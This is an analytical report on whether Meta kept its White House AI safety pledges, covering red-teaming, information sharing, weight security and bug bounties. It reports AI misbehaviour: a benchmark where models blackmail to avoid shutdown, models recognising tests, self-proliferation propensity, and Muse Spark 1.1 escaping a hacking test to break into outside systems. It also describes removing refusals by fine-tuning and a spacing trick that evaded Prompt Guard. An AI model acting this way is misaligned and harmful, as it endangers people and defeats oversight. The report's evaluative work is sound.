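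So the awareness problem matters more for tests of honesty and self-preservation than for tests of biology and hacking. It also casts some doubt on the fall from 47.7% to 1.1% on Agentic Misalignment, a public benchmark in which a model can, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The whole improvement could come from better training, or from the model having learned to recognise the scenario. Meta reports that Muse Spark 1.1 scored 55.1% on a Google DeepMind test of how well a model can work out its own circumstances, up from 29.3% for its predecessor.

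Meta deserves credit for publishing Apollo's unflattering finding. It had promised that its new reports would show "where our evaluations fell short", and in this case it did so.

### Is the coverage gap closed?

Meta has mostly closed the gap on tool use. It tested whether Muse Spark 1.1 would carry out harmful jobs with tools, whether hidden instructions could hijack it, and how well it could hack when given the right software. Meta did less to test the model's control of physical equipment. In the closest test, the model had to write instructions for liquid-handling laboratory machines, and it scored 93.7%.

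Whether Meta tested for self-replication is harder to settle. Meta ran PropensityBench before releasing Muse Spark, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. This benchmark gives a model simulated access to dangerous tools and measures how often it chooses them under pressure, such as a shortage of resources. Its 5,874 scenarios cover four areas, including self-proliferation, or spreading copies of itself. Muse Spark chose harmful actions less often than other leading models.

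That is more than Wang and colleagues found for the Llama models, but it measures a model's inclination, while the White House text covers its capacity to copy itself. A model with little inclination to copy itself could still be able to do so if told to. The university gives no separate result for self-proliferation either, and the summary scorecards for Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 contain no test of this ability. Meta's tests of hacking and autonomous research are indirectly relevant, since a model would need similar skills to gain access to a server and install itself there.

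A smaller gap may have opened in Meta's weapons testing. The pledge names radiological weapons, and Meta tested Llama 2 for help with nuclear ones, but its current framework for severe risks covers only chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Meta's ordinary content rules may still cover radiological weapons. To check for bias, Meta ran standard benchmarks on Llama 2 and measured how evenly Llama 4 handled contested political questions. It also examined how Muse Spark handles differing cultural values, but chose not to publish figures for its general content-safety tests.

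### Testing a model that others will modify

These results describe a model as Meta built it, but other people can fine-tune (retrain) an open one. Training a model on a few hundred examples of compliance with harmful requests can remove most of its refusals. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues did this to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 and kept its general abilities.

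A 98% refusal rate is therefore little reassurance about an open model. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge. Someone could train the model on virology papers and make it more capable than the version Meta tested, so even a test with refusals switched off may understate the danger.

Meta ran some tests of Muse Spark on a "helpful-only" version that had not had alignment training, and it used a similar version of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training. These tests show roughly what an attacker could get by removing the safeguards. But Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, explaining that "we assume a threat model of a user without access to model weights". It made the same exclusion for Contemplating.

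The exclusion made sense for closed models, but not for the two Muse models that Meta has since opened, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) covered Muse Glimmer's release in August. Muse Spark Open is the greater concern. It is a later version of the Muse Spark line, whose first two releases Meta considered potentially dangerous in biology and chemistry without safeguards. Some of those safeguards, such as monitoring users for long-term patterns of misuse, work only while people use the model through Meta. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which makes it expensive to fine-tune, but Meta advertises that it can run on a high-end desktop Mac.

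Developers can test for this. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3. It is unclear whether Meta did anything similar before publishing Muse Spark Open. Meta's accounts of testing the Llama models, which it always meant to open, describe no such attempt. The closest is the Llama 3.1 weapons study, in which Meta gave the model tools and scientific papers but did not retrain it to cause harm.

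Meta replies that publishing its models improves testing. In its 2023 statement, it argued that with thousands of outside contributors "we can more quickly find potential risks in systems and work to mitigate them". It also accepted that some models are not suitable for open release. The argument for outside testing is strong for ordinary faults such as bias or insecure code, because many people can look for them and Meta can fix them in the next version.

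The case for relying on community testing is much weaker for severe risks. If an outsider discovers that a fine-tuned model gives real help with a pathogen, Meta cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. The pledge also concerns what a company does before release, and community testing starts afterwards.

### Verdicts on red-teaming

The White House text does not mention modified versions, so the last row applies the Seoul wording on foreseeable misuse.

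| Part of the pledge | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Met | Meta described its own tests of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and the Muse models, though with almost no detail for Llama 4 |
| External testing | Met | Outside vendors tested Llama 2, and Apollo and others tested Muse Spark; outsiders' part in testing Muse Wonder is unclear |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Met | Meta ran a controlled study for Llama 3.1 and detailed tests for Muse Spark |
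| Radiological weapons | Unverifiable | Meta reported a brief test of nuclear risks for Llama 2, but its current framework leaves them out |
| Hacking | Met | Meta published results for Llama 3.1 and the Muse Spark models |
| Tool use | Met | Meta did some testing for Llama 3.1 and much more for Muse Spark 1.1, but little on physical equipment |
| Self-replication | Unverifiable | Meta described no test for Llama, and the known test of Muse Spark measured inclination rather than ability |
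| Bias and other societal risks | Met | Meta tested Llama 2 and Llama 4 for bias, but published less about Muse Spark |
| Versions that others have modified (Seoul) | Unverifiable | Meta excluded malicious fine-tuning for closed models, and it is unclear whether it tested for it before opening Muse Spark Open |

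## Did Meta share safety information with governments and other companies?

In the second White House commitment, Meta promised to help share safety information with other developers and governments. It has since joined the industry's main body for sharing this information, ten months after four competitors founded it. Its record with governments is weaker. In June 2026 it was reportedly the only major American developer without an agreement to let the US government test its models.

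### What Meta promised

The companies said they would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about risks to trust and safety, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. They also committed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and good practice. That forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats.

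The commitment to share safety information makes most sense when a developer should tell some people about a risk but not everyone. For example, a developer might discover that a certain style of prompt gets its model to explain a step in making a nerve agent. Other companies' models may well have the same weakness. Publishing the prompt would help attackers, but telling no one would leave those models vulnerable.

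The wording is loose, though. A company can work toward sharing information for years without sharing any, and the forum "can" be used for warnings but doesn't have to be. The only definite duty is to set up or join a forum. The scope clause does not limit this commitment.

### Counting publication as sharing

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked several leading developers for their policies in nine areas, including "model reporting and information sharing". Under that heading, Meta quoted the White House commitment and wrote that for Llama 2 it had "developed and shared a number of accompanying artefacts". These were the launch website, a guide to responsible use, the licence with its list of banned uses, the research paper and the model card. Meta also mentioned two new "system cards", which explain its consumer AI features to the public. Everything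 on the list was public, and Meta described no private channel to any company or government.

Meta listed only these documents under the heading for this commitment and did not say outright that they fulfilled it. Wang and colleagues treated the list as a claim of compliance and rejected it because they "only awarded points to companies for information sharing beyond public disclosure".

Meta's reading is partly defensible. The White House text does not require the sharing to be private, and the phrase "beyond public disclosure" comes from the researchers. Every government and company can read a published paper, including small ones that no closed forum would admit. Meta was also answering a British question, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes this area as serving both "government visibility" and users who want to make well-informed choices.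 Public documents were a reasonable answer to that question, but a poor answer to the commitment that Meta chose to quote.

The companies' sixth commitment was to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations. If publication also counted as sharing, the second commitment would add little to the sixth beyond joining a forum. The second commitment also refers to attempts to get around safeguards. A developer can publish general findings about such attempts, as Meta did when it described the kinds of attack its testers had tried on Llama 2, but it should not publish the details of an attack that still works.

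Meta released the Llama 2 documents with the model, three days before it made the commitment, so only the system cards could reflect anything it did afterwards. Meta partly acknowledged this when it said it had signed because the commitments matched things it had been building into its products for years. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the promise changed what Meta shared.

The Seoul text, which Meta signed in May 2024, is even harder to reconcile with this reading, because it distinguishes what companies publish from the more detailed information they should share with governments.

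A better argument for Meta is that publishing a model's weights shares more than any private briefing could. A government laboratory can download Llama, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as it likes without asking Meta. Governments do test models from companies well outside their control. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish its weights that month (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

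But that evaluation came after the model's launch, when a warning does little good because a developer cannot recall an open model. Access before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones. The argument also does not apply to closed models such as Muse Spark and Muse Wonder.

Open release limits what Meta can share, because it cannot monitor attempts to defeat the safeguards on other people's copies of Llama. It can see attempts against its own Meta AI assistant, though, and since April 2026 it has offered its strongest models only through its own services, so it should now have much more to share than in 2023.

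### Sharing with other companies

Meta could have made a stronger case in 2023 by pointing to the part of the commitment about shared standards. The White House gave one example of such a standard, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Meta was then launching an American programme in which companies would try out that framework and send NIST their feedback. Meta mentioned the programme in the same British statement, but under research. The programme came closer to the commitment than a licence and a launch website did, although it was not a forum for exchanging warnings about dangerous capabilities.

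In February 2024 Meta joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations that NIST convened. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study belonged to it and earned the point for joining a forum. The researchers gave no further credit for membership because they found no evidence that the consortium handled non-public information about risks. They said a forum counted as handling such information only if it restricted who could join and what members could do with what they learned.

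The Frontier Model Forum fits the commitment better. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the month of the White House ceremony, and Meta and Amazon joined in May 2024. Meta released Llama 3 in the ten months between. It may have warned its competitors about risks informally during that time, but it belonged to no known body where the leading developers exchanged confidential findings.

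In March 2025 the forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These categories closely match those in the White House commitment. The exchanges are confidential because members could not otherwise speak freely about attacks that still work. Outsiders therefore know that Meta has a suitable channel, but not whether it has ever used it to report anything.

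The same uncertainty affects Meta's score in the study, because all three of its points for information sharing came from its memberships, and a company that attended meetings but shared nothing would have received the same points. The forum's six members and IBM got the point for sharing with other companies.

### Access for government testers

Meta missed the fourth point, for sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it. In August 2024 both signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, direct access to their models to assess the risks. The researchers did not count selling AI to government agencies, testifying before Congress or answering official investigations. Fourteen of the 16 companies, including Google and Microsoft, fell short of this standard, so Meta's position was not unusual at the end of 2024.

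In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with the institute, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration had also renegotiated the two existing agreements to suit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The new agreements cover evaluations before release and related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

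The agreements appear to have some substance. CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. These versions matter most for testing an open model.

On 23 June the New York Times reported that the administration had been emailing Meta to press it to agree to AI reviews. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) relayed the report, which cited four people familiar with the request and described Meta as the only major US developer without an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) cautioned in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that the account rested on the newspaper's reporting and not on any official disclosure.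 But Meta confirmed that it had not yet signed when it told Reuters "we hope to sign the agreement soon".

Meta had therefore launched Muse Spark in April without such an agreement. It may still have given officials access informally, though it did not mention this in its reply. On 9 July it released Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had rated "high risk" before it applied safeguards. Muse Glimmer, Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open followed by mid-October. It is unclear whether Meta signed before any of these releases, or has signed at all. The timing matters most for Muse Spark Open, because testing before release was the government's last chance to influence what people could download.

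Meta told Reuters only that it was "working through the details". A developer might reasonably be cautious because it worries about what officials would do with their findings. Stanciuc described the reviews as voluntary "at least in name", and in the same month the government ordered Anthropic, which already had an agreement, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models.

Releasing model weights openly does not explain the delay. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to offer their "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. Meta could give officials those 30 days and publish the weights afterwards, and its flagship model at the time was closed anyway.

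Outsiders also know little about the terms. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). More than a month later it still had not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Even if Meta announced that it had joined, the public could not easily tell what it had agreed to.

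There is less evidence about Meta's cooperation with Britain. The country's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it is unclear whether Meta has ever given the institute a model before release. A British test of Llama would not prove that Meta had cooperated, since the institute could have downloaded the weights. Better evidence would be an account like those the British and American institutes published in late 2024 of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

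### Reports on models that Meta uses internally

A model can pose risks before anyone outside the company has used it. For example, employees might let an unreleased model write and run code on the company's systems, and it might do something they did not intend. Governments would be unlikely to learn about this unless the company told them.

In April 2026 Meta promised to share safety information with governments. Under the second version of its safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it will regularly assess whether internal use of its models could cause a catastrophe and will, "as appropriate", give "relevant authorities" a summary. The summary should draw on Meta's monitoring of its models and on tests designed around the risks of internal use. Meta also promised faster updates if it sees dangerous capabilities rising faster than ever before. The Director of Alignment and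 Risk, who reports to the chief AI officer, is responsible for these reports.

This is more specific than anything Meta said about governments in 2023, but it leaves Meta to decide which authorities are relevant, what counts as regular and when a summary is appropriate. Meta did not promise to tell the public when it sends a summary, and it is unclear whether Meta has sent any.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law very probably covers Meta. If it does, Meta must already send California something close to what it promised, so whether it also shares information voluntarily may matter less. But the state keeps the summaries confidential, and sending them to California does not give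 federal or British testers the information.

The new framework also makes Meta's 2023 position harder to defend. It provides for public reports on each major model and separate summaries for authorities, so Meta now accepts that governments should sometimes receive safety information that it does not publish. A footnote about planning for new threats also concedes that Meta will have to work with government officials on some catastrophic risks because they have the necessary knowledge.

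### Verdicts on information sharing

Whether Meta kept its pledge to share safety information with other companies depends on how much joining a forum counts. The commitment's one definite requirement was to establish or join a forum, and Meta joined a suitable one. Nobody outside the forum knows what Meta contributes, so a stricter reader could call this half of the pledge unverifiable, but that would demand more than the companies promised.

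"Missed" would be too harsh a verdict on sharing with governments, because Meta promised only to work toward sharing, was negotiating an agreement in June 2026, and may have briefed officials privately. But "unverifiable" would be too generous, because Meta explained how it was meeting the commitment and its explanation does not match the commitment's wording. An agreement signed since June would improve the verdict from the date of signing, but not for the three years before.

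| Part of the pledge | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with companies | Met, from May 2024 | Evidence that Meta had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges would make it missed |
| Sharing with governments | Reinterpreted | A signed testing agreement or an official account of a test before release would make it met; confirmation from officials that Meta had given them only public documents and had made no real effort to do more would make it missed |
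| Summaries of internal-use risk (2026 framework) | Unverifiable | Confirmation from Meta or an authority that Meta had sent a summary would make it met |

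## Did Meta protect the weights of unreleased models?

Nobody outside Meta can tell how well it guarded its Llama models before publishing them, because it said very little about it. It has said more since April 2026, when it began keeping its best models closed, but it still gives almost no detail about how it would catch an employee stealing one.

In the third White House commitment, companies promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". An insider threat is someone who misuses legitimate access, such as an engineer who copies a model before leaving for a competitor.

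Weights are ordinary files, so they are easy to copy. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have everything that an open release provides.

### What the pledge requires

Under the White House text, companies must limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it, set up a "robust insider threat detection program", and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The insider programme should match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. For Meta, those presumably include the software that ranks posts and advertisements, but outsiders don't know how Meta guards that software either.

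The duties to protect weights do not stop a company from publishing them. They cover only unreleased weights, and their stated purpose is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", which implies that a company can sanction a release. Meta did not break the pledge by publishing Llama 3.1, and its duty to guard that model's weights ended with publication.

Until release, though, Meta had to treat the weights as "core intellectual property" throughout training and testing, even though it planned to give them away. An open developer has a weaker commercial reason to do this, since a thief takes only what everyone will soon have. But the safety reason is as strong as for any other company, because Meta does not know whether a model is safe to publish until it finishes testing.

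Meta does not release the weights of all its models. It previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 and does not appear to have released it since. It also keeps "helpful-only" versions of the Muse models for testing, which would be more useful to a criminal than the public versions.

The duty also continues for any model that Meta offers only through its own services. "Unreleased" describes the weights, not the product, so launching Muse Spark in the Meta AI assistant did not end the duty. Muse Spark was also "proprietary" in the ordinary sense, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it. The duty for Muse Spark 1.2 lasted until 15 October 2026, when Meta published the weights as Muse Spark Open, while the duty for Muse Wonder has no foreseeable end.

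The headline commits companies to "invest", which is a promise of effort, so a leak does not prove that a company broke the pledge. A company with poor security could also avoid leaks for years by luck.

### Why Meta scored zero

Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had published by the end of 2024, and gave Meta zero out of three points for this pledge. Ten other companies also got zero, but Meta was the only one of the eleven that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. No company got all three points.

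The researchers based Meta's three zeros on its October 2023 statement for the British AI summit. Meta wrote that it trained and tested AI models in physically secure computing environments "supported by a variety of insider threat detection programs". For the frontier models that the White House pledge covered, it used the future tense, saying that it "will limit access" to staff whose jobs require it and "will have in place" a robust programme for detecting insider threats. Most of this passage repeats the White House text nearly word for word.

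By then, three months had passed since Meta made the pledge, which the White House had said would take effect immediately. The future tense may still have been accurate, because Llama 2 was not powerful enough for the pledge to cover it, and Meta may not yet have had a model that was.

On cybersecurity, Wang and colleagues wrote that Meta did not specifically say it applied security practices to the Llama weights. On insider threats, they wrote that Meta had stated an intention without giving evidence that it had carried it out. They gave exactly the same reason for the zero on limiting access, which looks like a copying error because the reason is about insider threats, not access. The zero is still easy to explain, since Meta had only said that it would limit access.

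Five companies did better:

| Company | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 of 3 | Controls that require two people, and other measures specific to weights; an insider-risk programme |
| Microsoft | 2 of 3 | Security controls specific to models; access controls, with a log of requests |
| OpenAI | 2 of 3 | Secure research environments; an internal service that manages access to weights |
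| Amazon | 1 of 3 | A description of how it secures weights on its cloud service |
| Google | 1 of 3 | Access only for staff with a business need |
| Meta | 0 of 3 | Nothing |

The researchers scored some companies more strictly than others. Google got its point for a general account of how it protects its production services, while Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection missed the same point because their access rules did not mention weights. Anthropic got the only point for insider threats because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider-threat programme. Meta's statement also indicated that it had such programmes for its AI computing environments, so a more generous scorer could have given it one point. But Meta distinguished those programmes from the one it promised for frontier weights.

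Another problem is that Wang and colleagues judged Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights were already public, so the pledge no longer required Meta to protect them. The relevant weights at the end of 2024 were those of models still in development. Meta could hardly have published details about a model it had not announced, but it could have described how it generally protected unreleased weights.

Secrecy justifies leaving out details of a company's defences, but not leaving outsiders unsure whether basic protections exist. A full account of the defences could help a thief, but a disclosure like Anthropic's, that two people must approve a sensitive action, helps much less. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sets out five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable governments. A company could name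 the level it is aiming for without revealing its methods.

### Two leaks of Llama weights

The better-known leak came before the pledge. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, the first of the Llama models, and offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then the weights had spread too widely to remove. In June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak, and Meta made the White House commitments six weeks later.

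The leak probably came from one of the many people outside Meta who had been sent the files, not from a break-in. The pledge did not exist yet, and it is unclear whether it would have covered such a release. The weights were proprietary, because the licence restricted their use, but Meta had already released them to a large group. If they still counted as unreleased, sending them to so many outsiders would be hard to reconcile with limiting access to people whose jobs require it. The leak is better evidence about this kind of restricted release, which became an open one within days, than about Meta's internal security.

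The second leak happened while the pledge was in force. On 22 July 2024, the day before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, people on 4chan and Reddit reportedly shared a link to what appeared to be the base model, the version before Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. It is unclear who leaked it. It could have been a Meta employee or someone at one of the companies preparing to offer the model on launch day, which presumably needed the files early.

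The leak did little direct harm, because Meta published the base model itself the next day, so anyone who used the link gained only a few hours. It would have mattered much more if Meta had found a serious danger in its final checks, because Meta could no longer have withheld the model. The more testing a developer has left when a model leaks, the more serious the leak is, because the developer could still have found a reason not to release it.

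The leak is also weak evidence about Meta's security. Somebody apparently moved hundreds of gigabytes of unreleased weights out of an authorised group without being stopped. But that group was probably at its largest just before launch, and Meta may have guarded the files much more closely during training. If the source was a partner, the leak would also raise the question of what security Meta required from companies that received its weights early.

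### What Meta's safety frameworks require

Meta first tied the security of a model's weights to how dangerous the model is in February 2025, when it published the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025). It changed the rules in April 2026 with the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Risk level | First framework | Second framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Access for "a small number of experts"; protection against hacking and theft as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" | "Heightened access controls", which senior staff oversee, against tampering and theft, with the same limit on feasibility and cost |
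| High | Access for "a core research team"; protection against hacking and theft | "Heightened access controls" and protection against tampering and theft |
| Moderate or lower | Depends on how Meta plans to release the model | Depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model |

Oddly, both versions let Meta consider what is commercially practicable when it protects critical-risk models, which are the most dangerous, but make no such exception for high-risk ones. This may be because the measures for critical models are meant to be stricter and so are more likely to be impractical. Even so, the exception lets Meta cite cost as a reason for weaker protection of the models whose theft would do the most damage.

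The second version is also vaguer about who gets access. The first version's "core research team" is a recognisable limit, but the second's "heightened" controls could mean almost anything stricter than before. Meta acknowledges that the access restrictions needed for critical-risk models are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need to work with the model.

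Neither version of the framework makes a definite promise for models of moderate or lower risk, although the White House pledge makes no exception for them. Meta considers models at that level safe to publish, so the first framework added little for a Llama model on its way to open release. A model's risk level also depends on test results. Meta may not know during early training that a model will turn out to be high-risk, so its ordinary security matters more in that period than anything in the table.

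The second framework improves on the first in one way. Meta promised that its preparedness reports, which explain the tests and safeguards behind each major release, would include an overview of how it protects weights against "external or internal threats". California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company, so a law now backs much of what Meta promised voluntarily in 2023.

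### What the Muse reports disclose

In its April 2026 report on Muse Spark, Meta described its protection of weights in five short points. It keeps a central inventory of weights, tracks their location from the start of a project, and looks for unregistered copies. It gives each checkpoint (a saved version of a model) a sensitivity score and applies stricter controls to those with higher scores. It limits who can read or alter the weights. A central security operation watches for unauthorised access, tampering and theft, and other staff study likely attackers.

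This is much more than Meta said about Llama. Scoring individual checkpoints is particularly relevant to the pledge because it protects a model during training, not only once it is finished. By the standards Wang and colleagues applied to other companies, the description would probably earn Meta the point for cybersecurity and perhaps the one for limiting access. With both points, Meta would tie the study's top scorers.

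Meta's description still omits how many people have access to the weights and whether they all need it for their work. It does not mention a programme for detecting insider threats, although Meta's central monitoring could presumably catch an employee as well as a hacker. It also does not cite any outside audit or any test in which hired hackers tried to steal the weights. Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk before safeguards, so its framework required "heightened access controls", but the description does not make clear whether Meta applied them.

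These omissions matter because Meta's case for releasing Muse Spark depended on nobody stealing the weights. That case did not consider malicious fine-tuning, which a thief could do, and a thief would also escape the safeguards that run on Meta's servers. Meta's conclusion that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" would then no longer hold. Yet Meta's report of more than 150 pages covers weight security in about half a page.

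The next report gave no new details about how Meta secured its weights. Its two sentences on the subject refer readers to the April report and say that the approach has not changed. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) had said that Meta's protections would "keep pace" as its AI became more capable, and by July Meta could no longer rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high-risk in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry. The measures may not have needed to change, since the original model was already high-risk, but Meta did not explain why the same measures were enough.

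Even less information is available about Muse Wonder, the model most worth stealing, because Meta does not appear to have published its full safety report for the model.

### An escape from a test environment

No theft of Muse weights appears to have become public, but on 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed a different kind of failure. Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a test of its hacking abilities and broken into another organisation's systems. Osmonbekov (2026) reported the disclosure the next day in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*. On 7 August Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg that the incident raised "fundamental questions" about how Meta contains its models, detects unusual activity and decides when to relax safeguards during tests.

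This does not show that the model's weights were at risk. In a typical test of this kind, the weights sit on the servers that run the model, and the model can only send commands to a separate machine. Escaping from that machine does not give the model a copy of its weights. The incident is still relevant to the pledge because preventing theft also requires blocking unapproved connections and noticing unusual activity quickly, and Meta failed to block this connection. Meta's systems for storing weights may be much better isolated, but it has not published enough to show that.

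### Verdicts on securing weights

The 2024 leak is not enough for a verdict of "missed" in the Llama period. Nobody has established where the files came from, and Meta could have invested heavily in security and still suffered a leak. Meta's 2023 statement is not enough for "met" either, because it mostly restated the pledge as something Meta would do.

Meta deserves a better verdict on cybersecurity for the Muse period because it described specific measures, and a former employee or an auditor could contradict it if those measures did not exist.

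| Part of the pledge | Llama models, 2023–2025 | Muse models, 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity for weights | Unverifiable | Met for Muse Spark; unverifiable for Muse Wonder | Meta described specific measures only from April 2026 |
| Access only for staff who need it | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Meta says that it limits access, but not to whom |
| Insider-threat programme | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Meta promised one for frontier weights in 2023 and has not confirmed that it exists |

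## Can outsiders report flaws in Meta's models?

Outsiders can report flaws in Meta's models. Since 2023, Meta has paid people who find security bugs in its AI products, but it generally doesn't pay those who find a way around a model's safeguards or catch the model giving a harmful answer.

### What Meta promised

In the fourth White House commitment, the companies acknowledged that AI systems may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming. They promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to encourage people to disclose weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws and report them privately, so the company can fix them before anyone exploits them. Unlike the outside testing that Meta commissions, a public bounty is open to anyone and continues after release.

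Meta has run a bug bounty since 2011. It opened its generative AI features to bounty hunters in 2023 and explained in 2024 which flaws in its language models would qualify, according to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). Wang and colleagues gave Meta one of two possible points, for opening the bounty to AI.

### Which flaws earn a reward

A fault in Meta's website that let one user read another's conversations with the Meta AI assistant would be a security bug, even if the model behaved perfectly. A way around the safeguards, often called a jailbreak, is a fault in the model or its filters, as when the model explains how to make a nerve agent if the request is split over several messages. A model can also produce harmful output without an attacker, for example by giving dangerous medical advice to an ordinary user.

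Meta's bug bounty is mainly for security bugs. As of April 2026, Meta accepted reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as a way to extract their training data, and directed other feedback elsewhere. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama lists separate channels for reporting faults in the model, risky content, security bugs and violations of the policy. Only the channel for security bugs leads to the bounty.

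| Kind of flaw | Where to report it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Security bug | Meta's bug bounty | At least $500 if Meta decides to pay |
| Way round the safeguards | For Llama, a public GitHub page or a form for risky content | Usually none, unless it also puts data or accounts at risk |
| Harmful output | For Llama, the form for risky content | None |

In August 2026, Meta's *Payout guidelines* listed a group of rewards that appears to cover AI products. It offered up to $130,000 for gaining access to private user content, $30,000 for reaching sensitive internal data, $20,000 for triggering dangerous actions and $5,000 for "prompt smuggling", which presumably means hiding instructions in text that a model reads. The prompt smuggling reward comes closest to paying for a flaw in the model itself.

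These are maximums, and Meta paid for only about 6% of the reports it received in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it received nearly 10,000 reports and paid more than $2.3 million for nearly 600 of them. In 2025 it received about 13,000 and paid over $4 million for almost 800 valid reports. Meta does not say how many of these reports concerned AI, only that it had received "several impactful reports" on its generative AI tools by early 2025.

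Meta has a reasonable argument for the narrow scope. A security bug is usually either present or not, and an engineer can confirm it and fix it. Jailbreaks have endless variations, and blocking one may do little to prevent the next. A company that paid for every harmful answer could receive thousands of near-identical screenshots. Microsoft similarly excludes content-related issues from its AI rewards but gives people a way to report them.

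But a company can pay only for the serious cases. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose meaningful risks of abuse or harm, even if they are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Meta could do the same for, say, a jailbreak that reliably gets a model to help with biological weapons. This would be useful because Muse Spark remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, as Meta acknowledged in its April 2026 report on the model.

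Meta has taken a small step in this direction. Meta (2025) described an invitation-only pilot in which experienced research teams study abuse of its platforms "beyond traditional security vulnerabilities", with help from its engineers. None of the discoveries that Meta highlighted that year concerned an AI model. Researchers can also use 0din, an outside bounty programme that lists Muse Spark and two Llama 4 models among its targets, but Meta deserves little credit for that.

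### From report to fix

Meta's reporting system worked fairly well for a security bug in Meta AI. Sandeep (2025), in *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts*, describes finding the bug while editing an image he had made with the assistant. His browser sent Meta's server an identification number for the image. When he replaced it with the number of someone else's image, the server returned that person's picture and the prompt used to make it. The server didn't check who owned the image, and the numbers were predictable enough to guess.

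He reported the bug on 26 December 2024. Meta deployed a temporary fix on 24 January 2025, confirmed a full one on 24 April and paid him $10,000. It told him it had found no evidence of abuse. Four weeks is a long time to leave private prompts exposed, but Meta fixed the problem for every user at once, without anyone having to install anything. The bug was in the website, not the language model, so this case is weak evidence of how Meta handles faults in the models themselves.

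Reports about safeguards can turn out differently. With Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta released Prompt Guard, a small open model that screens text for jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Within days Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence, found that he could get attacks past it by removing the punctuation and putting spaces between the letters, and he reported this publicly on GitHub. About nine months later, in April 2025, Meta released Prompt Guard 2, which it said was designed to resist such spacing tricks. Users had to download the new model to get the improvement.

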